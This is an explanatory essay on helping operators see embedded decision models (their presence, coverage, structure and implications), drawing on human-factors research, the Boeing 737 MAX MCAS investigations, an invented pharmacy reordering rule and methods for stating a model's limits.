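# Making the decision models inside automated systems visible to the people who operate them

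## Embedded models, operators and the four things an operator can know

An embedded decision model is a rule, forecast, score, optimiser or learned model that sits inside a larger system and makes or shapes that system's decisions. *An investigation of human-model interaction for model-centric decision-making* (German, 2017) describes models as simplifications of reality that people use to make sense of the world, anticipate outcomes and make decisions. That description covers a one-line rule for buying more paper when the cupboard is nearly empty, an optimiser that searches many possible plans for the one that does best on some measure such as cost, and a learned model that takes its settings from past data instead of from a programmer. Any of these is embedded once the system uses its output, often without a person asking for it.

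An autopilot contains control rules that move the wheel to keep the aircraft level. A hospital warning system may score each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and page a nurse when the score crosses a threshold. Software in a benefits office may rank claims by the likelihood of fraud, so that some are flagged and sent to a caseworker and the rest go straight to payment.

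Operators are people who run or supervise a system at work and can act on its output, such as the pilot, the nurse and the caseworker. The engineer who wrote the software is not an operator, and neither is the passenger, the patient or the claimant. An intervention is any act by which an operator changes, overrides, pauses or escalates what the system would otherwise do. For example, the pilot disconnects the autopilot, the nurse calls a doctor when the system has not raised an alert, or the caseworker releases a payment that the software has held back. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes human oversight in similar terms: at least one human operator monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary (EDPS, 2025).

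Whether an intervention helps depends on whether the system was right. Rejecting a wrong output is a caught error, and letting one through is a missed error. Rejecting a correct output is a needless override. Psychologists also call accepting wrong advice misuse and rejecting right advice disuse, as in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). Automation bias, the tendency to agree with automated output without checking it enough, is one cause of missed errors.

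### Why people stay in charge, and why the job is hard

Owners of systems that mostly run themselves rarely remove the people. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave two reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983): some modes of operation cost more to automate than the product is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them. Legal requirements are now a third reason. The law firm DLA Piper describes human oversight as a central requirement for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, and notes that data protection law has long treated human intervention as a safeguard when a machine makes decisions about a person.

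Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) give a further reason in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*. They observe that no designer can foresee the right response to every disturbance, so the designer needs a representative on site. On their account, the designer's decisions remain in the automatic system, and the operator completes the design for cases that nobody planned for. The operator is therefore more than a backup for when the computer fails, and has to finish work that somebody else began, often years earlier and with little explanation.

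Bainbridge argues that this job gets harder as the automation gets better. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, chiefly to watch and to take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires practised skill. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. But skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching screens may now handle the plant like a novice, just when a fault calls for unusual handling. Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way, and so does a feel for its present state. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to pick up that feel, which an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do.

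Watching is no easier, because vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need alarms to detect problems, but it is then unclear who will notice when an alarm has failed. Managers may ask for a written log to keep the operator alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

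The organisation installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see what standard the operator should apply. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". She concludes that an operator who must follow the details needs a computer that uses methods and a pace a person can follow, even where another method would be more efficient. She also concludes that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

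Bainbridge reasoned from studies of process plants and flight decks. The half-hour limit concerns people watching displays that rarely change, so it does not apply directly to a caseworker who opens one file after another. The argument about checking still applies, because it depends on why the organisation bought the model.

Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed a lack of feedback rather than automation itself. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In another case, which a pilot voluntarily reported in 1987, an autopilot quietly offset the growing imbalance from a fuel leak. The crew found the leak because the second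 officer mentioned an odd gauge reading to the captain. Norman wrote that if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot, the first officer would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more."

The two accounts are closer than Norman's title suggests, because Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can hide a failure by counteracting its symptoms. Norman adds that the information was technically available in the cockpit the whole time, since autopilots move the same wheel that pilots use and anyone could have seen it turning. In both cases, nobody noticed early enough. Displaying a fact therefore does not ensure that the operator knows it.

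### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

The usual name for the remedy is transparency, a confusing term because engineers use it in two opposite senses. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a study for the American nuclear industry, distinguishes them. In human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines, "seeing-into transparency" means that the operator can observe a system's responsibilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. In remote control, computer networking and mobile communications, "seeing-through transparency" means that the technology works so well that users don't notice it and seem to be in direct contact with the task.

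A designer who promises "transparent automation" may thus mean to show the operator everything or to show nothing, and both can be reasonable. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a loss of traction during braking and steering without telling the driver. Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year and see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. They also class the flight-control software behind two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as seeing-through design. Showing everything, if taken to an extreme, would almost certainly overload operators with information. In 2020 they found no guidance on how to choose between the two approaches. A sensible first question is whether anyone will ever have to step in. Drivers do not take over from stability control during a skid, but a pilot may have to take over from almost any automated system on the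 aircraft.

Some computer scientists who work on explainable AI, which aims to make the output of complex models understandable to people, use "transparent" more narrowly, only for models simple enough to understand as they are. For other models, they speak of explanation after the fact. Either approach can serve seeing-into transparency. But as Skraaning and colleagues point out, these methods were first meant for the people who build models, and an explanation that helps a developer find a bug may be of little use to a nurse.

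The idea of seeing into a machine is older than the term "transparency". Tatasciore and colleagues note that earlier writers called it visibility or observability. Skraaning and colleagues prefer "apparency", which they credit to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The psychologist Robert Hoffman made the same case in a 2019 discussion (Warden, Carayon and colleagues, *The National Academies Board on Human System Integration (BOHSI) Panel*). He called "transparency" perhaps a misuse of a metaphor, because people cannot understand what they cannot see. His objection is fair, since people don't see a transparent pane, but "transparency" has remained the common term.

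Skraaning and colleagues note that a glass box can make automation visible to operators without giving them any way to change what it does.

### Presence, coverage, structure and implications

Seeing-into transparency covers several kinds of knowledge, and in practice an operator can have some without the others. This section separates four of them to organize the subject, but the division is not an established standard. Skraaning and colleagues reported in 2020 that no standard taxonomy of automation transparency existed, and they expected any agreement across disciplines to be slow and contentious.

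Presence is the fact that a model is operating at a given point in the system. A caseworker may assume that the forty files in the morning queue are in order of arrival when a fraud score has sorted them. Even an experienced, conscientious caseworker who is free to reorder the queue would then have no reason to question the order.

Coverage means which cases the model handles and which of those it handles reliably. An operator can know that a model exists but be wrong about which cases it handles. A nurse who has seen many sepsis alerts may not know that the score runs only on adult wards, and so may take the absence of an alert on a children's ward as a good sign. A score can also run on every patient in the hospital and still be unreliable for those who differ from the patients whose data was used to develop it.

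Structure covers the model's inputs, how it combines them, and what it is meant to achieve. Our caseworker might know that the score exists and covers every housing claim, but not that a recent change of address moves a claim up the queue, or whether the score is meant to detect fraud or overpayments of any kind. The aim is the hardest part to recover. Rasmussen and Goodstein found that engineers document fairly well how equipment works, but that the reasons for a design choice seldom reach the operators. Often the reasons survive only in the minutes of project meetings, because the person who knew them has moved to another post. Yet an operator deciding whether to override an interlock, a device that blocks an action under certain conditions, needs to know what the block was for.

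Implications are what the structure leads the model to do in a particular case or in changed conditions. A person can know a rule and fail to work out its consequences. Pilots know that an autopilot corrects a drift to one side, but the China Airlines crew did not see in time that, with an engine failing, the autopilot would steadily increase its correction and hide the problem until it could correct no further.

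Operators do not always learn in the order from presence to implications. Staff who see the same situation every week learn what a system will do in it without anyone explaining its structure. Rasmussen and Goodstein make a similar point about the reasons for a design, which they say staff in systems of moderate size and risk pick up from experience because they meet the effects so often. Staff cannot learn this way about rare events, which are what the operator is there to handle. Structure is worth knowing because it lets a person work out an implication that nobody on the shift has met.

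### What the SAT model covers

Human factors researchers already have a well-known scheme for what an operator should see. It is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. An agent, in their usage, is a robot or a piece of software that acts with some independence. They adapted the scheme from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which distinguishes perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. SAT turns these into three levels of information about the agent:

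- Level 1 gives the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 gives its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account.
- Level 3 gives its projection of what will follow: predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

Chen and colleagues number the levels but call them "simply different aspects" rather than successive steps. They give the example of an operator under time pressure, who may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. All three levels are meant to help the operator decide whether to intervene, and they succeed if operators accept more correct output and reject more wrong output. Chen and colleagues state that trust need not rise, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. They also account for a case that simpler tallies miss,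 in which the operator rightly overrides a wrong output but replaces it with another wrong one.

SAT and the fourfold division overlap a good deal. Goals and reasoning belong to structure, and projected outcomes belong to implications. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) shows how knowing the structure can lead an operator to the implications. An agent reports that its plan respects three constraints. The operator, who has intelligence reports that the agent lacks, sees that one constraint no longer matters and tells the agent to drop it. Without the reasoning, the operator might not have realised that the plan was worse than it needed to be.

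Coverage fits the SAT pattern less well. A stated likelihood of success gives some indication of whether the agent is fit for the present case, and Chen and colleagues do want operators to know, for instance, that an unmanned vehicle is unreliable in certain terrain. But if the model leaves a case out altogether, it produces no goal, reasoning or projection for that case, so a SAT display has nothing to show when the operator most needs to be told.

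SAT has no level for presence, because it assumes the operator knows the automation is there. That assumption was reasonable in the settings SAT was developed for. In one of the projects that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, soldiers work with a robotic mule that carries supplies, and a display shows its current plan, the main motive behind it and the resources it expects to use. The soldiers can see the mule, and anyone who consults its display already knows it exists. Endsley's list for the 2019 panel makes the same assumption. She wrote that operators need to understand what the automation is doing and why, what it will do next, and the limits of its performance. This covers structure, implications and the fitness half of coverage, but only for automation the operator already knows about. A fraud score in a benefits system has no physical form and may have no display, so its operators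 may not know it is there. SAT's record in experiments is uneven, but it remains a good account of what to show about a known agent.

### A pharmacy that orders for itself

An invented example makes the four kinds of knowledge easier to compare. A hospital pharmacy runs a stock system that reorders drugs automatically. It orders a drug when the stock falls to five days of average demand, measured over the last 28 days, plus 200 units. Delivery takes five days, and the 200 units are a reserve. The rule leaves out new drugs.

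The rule is an embedded decision model simple enough that anyone on the staff could understand it in a minute. The operators are the pharmacists and technicians on shift, who can intervene by ordering early, cancelling an order, changing its size or raising the matter with the purchasing department.

Staff who are unaware of the rule's presence assume that a colleague in purchasing places the orders, so they don't realise there is a rule to check. Staff who don't know its coverage know the rule exists but expect it to reorder a drug that came into use last week, which it doesn't cover. Staff who don't know its structure know which drugs it covers, but not that it bases orders on the past 28 days of demand without taking the wards' plans into account. Staff who don't know its implications can recite the whole rule but can't predict what it will do in a week when demand for a drug suddenly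 doubles.

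## Presence: knowing that a model is at work

To know that a model is at work, an operator has to connect it with a particular result. A pharmacist lacks this knowledge if she thinks a colleague placed the drug order on her screen, or if she has heard that the hospital uses "some algorithms" but does not connect them with the order. Knowing that a model is present is the least demanding of the four kinds of knowledge, because it does not require understanding how the model works.

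Presence means knowing both that the model exists in the system and that it is acting now. A pharmacist can learn the first fact once, from a manual or an induction session, and it stays true until somebody changes the software. The second can change from minute to minute. Suppose the reordering rule stops whenever the stock database goes offline, and a purchasing clerk then orders by hand. A pharmacist who remembers the induction session still can't tell whether the rule or the clerk placed this morning's order. The pharmacist needs a live indicator, such as a lamp, a line on a screen or a label on the order, that changes when the model starts or stops acting.

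Operators need a live indicator that a model is running only if the model runs intermittently. If a fraud score ranks every queue every morning, a caseworker who knows that the score exists also knows that it has been applied. Live indicators are most useful when they distinguish a model that is waiting from one that has failed, because in both cases the operator sees nothing happen.

### What MCAS did

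The best documented case of missing presence is the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manuals.

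Most of what follows comes from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, and *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Democratic staff wrote the House report, which is harsher about motives than the Indonesian one but quotes Boeing's internal records at length.

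In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, so the engines had to go further forward and higher up. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), engine thrust now tended to pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one certification manoeuvre the control column also went slack where the rules require smooth resistance. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

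MCAS was a very simple decision model. It acted when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was high. It took the angle from a single sensor, although the aircraft carries two. The first design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 of the 4.2 degrees available in the nose-down direction. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move the stabiliser to its nose-down stop. Pilots correct this kind of pitch with the electric trim switch, which moves the stabiliser back, but using the switch reset MCAS, which could then act again five seconds later.

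### Why the manuals left it out

Boeing considered adding a cockpit light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate, and a design memo from November 2012 includes a mock-up of it. Boeing dropped the light. Its chief engineer for commercial aircraft later testified that an existing light for the Speed Trim System, an older function that also moves the stabiliser, met the same need. An employee's summary of a 2014 meeting shows that the question was still open then. According to the summary, "With annunciation, failure is minor", and without annunciation it is "major". The summary also includes the question "after all, what would the crew do?" and a remark that the speed trim system was not very reliable.

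According to KNKT, Boeing's stated reasons for omitting MCAS from the manuals were that it worked automatically in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures already covered anything they might have to do about it. A US regulation gave some support to this reasoning by barring from the flight manual any information that is not directly related to airworthiness or not under the crew's control. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the company did not want to add more information than pilots would find useful.

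Internal records also show a commercial reason. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. In May 2013 a group of employees met because they expected that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". An entry in Boeing's compliance database reads, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The group agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim.

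At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved the redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. At 11:16 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asking to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. He called it "completely transparent to the flight crew", using "transparent" to mean unnoticeable. The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

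Both kinds of reason probably played a part. An engineer can honestly believe that pilots don't need to know about a function and also be glad that not telling them saves money, and the House committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had judged badly. Boeing's lawyers replied that its employees had told regulators and customers about MCAS many times, by name. The evidence partly supports this. In July 2014, for instance, Boeing gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page training presentation with two slides on MCAS. But the information did not reach Southwest's pilots, and the slides described an earlier, weaker version of MCAS. An international review team found that the FAA, similarly, was partly aware of MCAS, but that the details were scattered among groups that had little contact. An organisation can therefore have a record of a model without its operators knowing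 that the model exists.

### What the crews faced

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down.

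MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in about six minutes. The captain trimmed it back up after each push and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which dealt with a symptom of the bad sensor and not with MCAS. The captain then handed over the controls without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed.

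KNKT identified several ways in which not knowing about MCAS made the situation harder to understand. A crew could mistake its movements for those of the Speed Trim System, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster. The correct response was the runaway stabiliser checklist, which has pilots switch off the electric trim. But a runaway stabiliser moves continuously, whereas this one stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switch and started again some seconds later. Pulling back on the column also normally interrupts nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that feature during MCAS operation. The pilots did not know this, so they wrongly believed that pulling back would still interrupt the trim.

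The evening before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They didn't know about MCAS either, but after it had activated twelve times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, they recognised a runaway stabiliser, switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta, where they landed safely. Knowing about MCAS was therefore not strictly necessary, but this crew had some advantages. The captain had discussed the sensor replacement with an engineer before departure, and another pilot travelling on board helped him. KNKT concluded that knowledge of MCAS would have raised the accident crew's chances, but this is a judgement based on two flights, not a measured effect. KNKT also lists the omission of MCAS from the manuals as only one of nine contributing factors, along with the botched sensor repair, sparse maintenance records and poor communication between the pilots.

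The crew could have seen that MCAS was acting, but only in a limited way. A trim wheel in the cockpit turns whenever the stabiliser moves, though the investigators thought the rattle of the shaking column might have drowned out its noise. The turning wheel shows that something is moving the stabiliser but not which function is doing it, just as the wheel in the China Airlines cockpit did not show that the autopilot was compensating for a failing engine.

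Boeing considered and rejected a cockpit light that would not have filled this gap, because it was meant to come on when MCAS failed to activate. On flight 610 MCAS activated repeatedly, so the light would probably have stayed dark. It would still have helped indirectly, because an "MCAS" label on the panel would have prompted every pilot to ask what MCAS was.

The crew was also missing another indication and did not know it. Earlier 737s could display a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, and Boeing had certified the MAX as having it too. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. It did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet, including Lion Air's aircraft. Boeing had traced the fault by August 2017 but judged that it did not affect safety, so it scheduled the correction for a later software update.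 A pilot trained on the older model would naturally have taken the absence of the message to mean that the sensors agreed. The message would also have pointed the mechanics to the bad sensor after the previous evening's flight.

Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the second crash. Its first bulletin after the Lion Air accident, on 6 November 2018, explained how to respond to unwanted nose-down trim but did not mention MCAS, and neither did the FAA's emergency directive the next day. On 10 November Boeing sent airlines a message explaining MCAS. Four months later MCAS activated four times on flight 302, and the crew lost control six minutes after take-off.

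Investigators disagree about the crew's part in the crash. Ethiopia's report blamed Boeing alone. The NTSB (2023), the US accident investigation board, objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. French investigators made similar criticisms, but AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) notes that neither agency disputed Boeing's role. On either account, telling airlines that MCAS existed was not enough to prevent a second crash. Part of the reason may be that such messages do not reach every pilot, as had happened at Southwest. Response time also matters. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The pilot presumably knew that MCAS existed, but took too long to recognise that it was acting and respond.

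Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts once rather than repeatedly, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. It also rewrote the manuals and the training. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or speed. Previously, a function could be left out of the manual because it acted without the crew. Flight manuals must now describe these automatic systems and explain what crews should do when one fails.

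### The argument for invisible automation

There is a serious argument that designers should not always reveal everything.

1. The function is fail-safe: if part of it breaks, the result is harmless.
2. Because of this, it never needs a human to step in.
3. Showing it would distract people from the things that do need them.

If all three premises are true, seeing the function doesn't help the operator and takes up some attention, so the designer should hide it. Skraaning and colleagues infer that the design of MCAS rested on the first two premises. They think the third may also have played a part, though they note that the evidence for this is thin. Distraction is a real concern in any case. They cite a 2009 experiment in a simulated nuclear control room as evidence that automation that displays its workings can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

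Electronic stability control in cars passes the test. If it fails, the driver still has an ordinary car that steers and brakes. When it works, it corrects a skid faster than the driver could join in, and a message during the skid would distract the driver at a critical moment. Carmakers hide only the system's moment-to-moment activity. The owner's manual describes the system, and a dashboard lamp comes on if it fails.

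MCAS failed the first premise, because one bad sensor was enough to make it dangerous. How a single sensor came to be acceptable is worth following. Aviation rules grade a failure by how bad its effects would be, and the worse the grade, the rarer the failure has to be. Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which allows a probability of up to one in 100,000. The next grade up, "hazardous", allows one in 10 million, and in practice that means using two sensors. KNKT made a rough estimate of how often the sensors really failed. About 250 aircraft flying an assumed 2,000 hours each gives 500,000 flight hours. With two sensors per aircraft, that is a million sensor hours, in which one sensor had failed:

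1 failure ÷ (500,000 hours × 2 sensors) = 1 in 1,000,000

The estimate rests on one event, a very small sample. Taken at face value, it means that whether a single sensor was acceptable depended on how the failure was graded. One sensor was reliable enough if the grade was "major" but ten times too unreliable if it was "hazardous".

The grade in turn depended on the pilots. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that a crew would respond to an unwanted activation within about three seconds and then trim the aircraft back to normal. It treated repeated activations as no worse than one because it assumed pilots would trim out each of them. The safety analysis therefore relied on pilots stepping in, while the case for leaving MCAS out of the manual was that they would not need to. These positions were consistent only if pilots could deal with the fault without knowing its cause. Boeing believed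 that they could, and this is the best defence of its decision. The crew on the evening before the crash did manage it, but they took minutes rather than the seconds assumed in the analysis.

This suggests a check that works for other systems as well. If the safety case for a hidden function relies on the operator at any point, the second premise is false by the designer's own account, and the operator has to know that the function exists. The check takes little effort, because somebody only has to read the safety analysis and the training plan side by side.

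The third premise is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't separate the two facts that make up presence, that a function exists and that it is acting. A live indication takes attention during the work, but a paragraph in a manual or an hour of training does not. These take reading time and money, and they add some clutter. The clutter isn't trivial, since the first officer of flight 610 needed about a minute to find the checklist he was looking for. But distraction in the cockpit bears only on whether to display that a function is acting, and is no reason to conceal that the function exists.

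Skraaning and colleagues speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had compared several sensors, if maintenance had been better and if the pilots had faced fewer other alerts. They therefore do not treat the MAX as a reason to reject invisible design. That seems fair, but it also shows how hard the first premise is to meet. Whether a function is fail-safe depends on its sensors, their maintenance and whatever else goes wrong at the same time, so a designer cannot establish it by inspecting the code.

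### How often people are unaware of a model

Nobody can give a general rate for how often people know that a model is at work. The most quoted figure is about consumers and is more than ten years old. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues studied 40 Facebook users and found that 62 percent did not know that an algorithm chose the posts in their news feed and thought they were seeing everything their friends posted. According to *Transparency and Accountability*, a chapter of an online textbook on building machine-learning systems, many participants were surprised and angry when they found out, above all about missing posts from close friends and family. When the researchers contacted them again later, the participants were no less satisfied with Facebook than before, used it more actively and felt more in control of it.

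The percentage is a poor guide to awareness today, when most people have heard of feed algorithms, and a worse one to awareness among trained staff. The participants' earlier beliefs are of more lasting interest. When a friend's posts were missing, they often concluded that the friend had decided to exclude them. They had noticed the model's effect and attributed it to something they already knew about, other people's choices. KNKT feared that pilots might similarly mistake MCAS for the familiar Speed Trim System, and the pharmacist who credits a colleague with the orders is making the same mistake. People who don't know about a model rarely feel that they are missing an explanation, because they already have one, so it is unwise to wait for operators to ask whether a model is involved.

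For staff, the evidence is anecdotal. The same chapter mentions several independent reports of hiring managers who did not know that a screening tool was automatically discarding many of the applicants for their vacancies. In the example it describes, the human resources department had installed the tool without telling the manager. These managers count as operators because they act on the shortlist and could have asked for the rejected applications, but nothing prompted them to ask. A shortlist looks the same whether few people applied or the software discarded most of the applications, unless the number discarded is printed at the top.

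## Coverage: knowing which cases the model handles and where it is fit

A hiring manager who learns that a screening tool sorts applications still needs to know which vacancies it is used for and whether it sorts their applications well. Coverage includes both the first question, routing, and the second, fitness.

An engineer can find out which cases the model handles by reading the code, but finding out whether it is fit for them takes testing. Fitness depends on what the model is used for. A fraud score may be accurate enough to decide which files a caseworker opens first, but not to stop a payment. A model can also become unfit without any change to the software, because the cases change.

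The two questions can have different answers for the same case, as the drugs in the invented hospital pharmacy show.

| | Shown to work for these cases | Not shown to work for these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model handles them | A painkiller with steady demand. Staff can leave the ordering to the rule and check it occasionally. | An antidote that the hospital uses a few times a year. The rule orders it anyway, and orders far too much. |
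| Model does not handle them | An ordinary drug that somebody left off the list by mistake. Staff have to order it, though the rule could. | A drug that came into use last week. Staff have to order it, and it runs out if they think the rule will. |

The model decides when to reorder the antidote, although it is unfit to make that decision. Average demand is close to zero, so the rule reorders whenever stock falls to about its fixed reserve of 200 units. The pharmacy therefore stores some 200 doses of a drug it hardly uses, and most expire. The order looks like every other order on the screen, so staff have no particular reason to question it.

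Staff may wrongly believe the model is monitoring the new drug. It is sensible to leave new drugs out, because they have no 28-day average. Suppose the pharmacy starts with 300 doses and the wards use 40 a day. The stock will last seven and a half days and delivery takes five, so somebody has to place an order within two and a half days. A technician who believes the rule covers every drug will see no order and conclude that there is enough in stock, because that is what no order means for most other drugs.

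### Stating the limits in advance

The simplest way to state coverage is an inclusion rule, which lists the conditions a case must meet to reach the model. For example, the sepsis score might run on every patient who is over 18, is on a general ward, and has had a blood pressure reading in the past twelve hours. Staff can check a patient against this list in seconds. But the list only describes which cases reach the model, and data errors can make even that wrong. If a clerk leaves the ward field blank for a patient in a corridor bed, the software may skip that patient even though they meet every condition. So it helps to show the excluded cases by name, as in "no score for these four patients".

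Engineers of self-driving vehicles use a broader statement called an operational design domain, which lists the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as on motorways, in daylight, below a certain speed and without heavy rain. The designer tests the system within those conditions. The vehicle or the driver then has to notice when the conditions no longer hold, so that the driver can take over or the vehicle can stop. This links routing to fitness, because the system is supposed to operate only where it has been tested. This approach works less well for conditions that are hard to measure, such as when rain becomes heavy, and for conditions that nobody thought to list.

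Chemists have a more mathematical version. They use statistical models to predict from a molecule's structure whether it is toxic, which saves time and animal tests. Principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2004 call for each such model to have a defined "applicability domain", meaning the range of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable. One common way to draw the limit uses a quantity called leverage, which measures how far a new chemical lies from the chemicals used to build the model. For a model with a single input, such as molecular weight, the formula is:

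leverage = 1/n + (x − mean)² ÷ S

Here n is the number of chemicals used to build the model, x is the new chemical's weight, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the original chemicals' weights from their mean. A common warning limit is three times the number of fitted coefficients, divided by n. For example, an invented model with two coefficients, built from 20 chemicals with a mean weight of 200 and an S of 50,000, has a limit of 3 × 2 ÷ 20 = 0.30. A chemical with a weight of 250 has a leverage of 0.05 + 2,500 ÷ 50,000 = 0.10, which is inside the domain. One with a weight of 320 has a leverage of 0.05 + 14,400 ÷ 50,000 = 0.34, which is outside.

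This gives a definite answer for each case, but the answer depends only on the inputs the chemist chose to measure. A chemical of ordinary weight may contain a reactive group that none of the original 20 had. The chemical's leverage would be low, but the prediction could be badly wrong.

Developers can also attach a label that lists a model's uses, test results and known weaknesses. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people such a label, called a "human-AI card", for a model that detects traffic lights in blurred photographs. The card listed the model's inputs, outputs, training data and aim, its average accuracy of 78 percent, and its accuracy on various kinds of picture. The model was 90 percent accurate on pictures with more than five traffic lights, 62 percent on those with one to four, and 86 percent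 on those with none.

A developer can use those figures to see where to improve the model, but they are of little use to a person looking at a blurred photograph, who can't tell which figure applies without already knowing whether the photograph contains a traffic light. The card also listed 75 percent for daytime or overcast weather, which a person can usually see. A label helps an operator only if it describes cases by features the operator can check before knowing the right answer.

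### Flagging unfamiliar inputs automatically

People forget labels, so some systems check each input as it arrives. One tool for this is an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the data used to train the model. A typical detector converts each input into a list of numbers and measures its distance to the most similar training examples. The developer sets a threshold by testing the detector on ordinary cases, and the system sends any input beyond the threshold to a person. The model's confidence score is a poor substitute because it can be very high even for inputs unlike the training data.

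When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most flags will be false alarms. Suppose an office receives 10,000 documents a day and 100 of them are unlike the training data. A detector that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will produce 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 85 percent of flags are false. Staff who review flags all day may well stop looking carefully. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more unfamiliar documents through.

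The detector also measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the model gets it wrong. A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, or fail on a familiar one because the world has changed, as when fraudsters start filing claims that look just like honest ones. A case that never reaches the model usually doesn't reach the detector either, so the detector would not flag the pharmacy's new drug.

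### Fencing in a model that nobody can explain

An organisation can also arrange the work so that the model receives only cases it can handle. This is called envelopment, after a factory robot's work envelope, the space its arm can reach. Factories mark that space with stripes on the floor and keep people out of it, so the robot does not need to recognise them. An AI model's envelope consists of limits on where it operates and on its training data, inputs, outputs and purposes.

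*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) studies envelopment at the Danish Business Authority, an agency of about 700 people that registers companies and checks their annual statements. The researchers examined eight machine-learning projects and interviewed data scientists, managers and caseworkers between 2018 and 2020. One of them also worked at the agency, which paid half the cost of his doctorate, and this gave the team unusually good access but made it less independent.

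In one project, an agency used a neural network to check whether documents had been signed. When an outside evaluator gave the model a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the picture as a signed document. The model had learned only from scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The agency then added a filter that removes pictures of anything other than paper documents before they reach the model.

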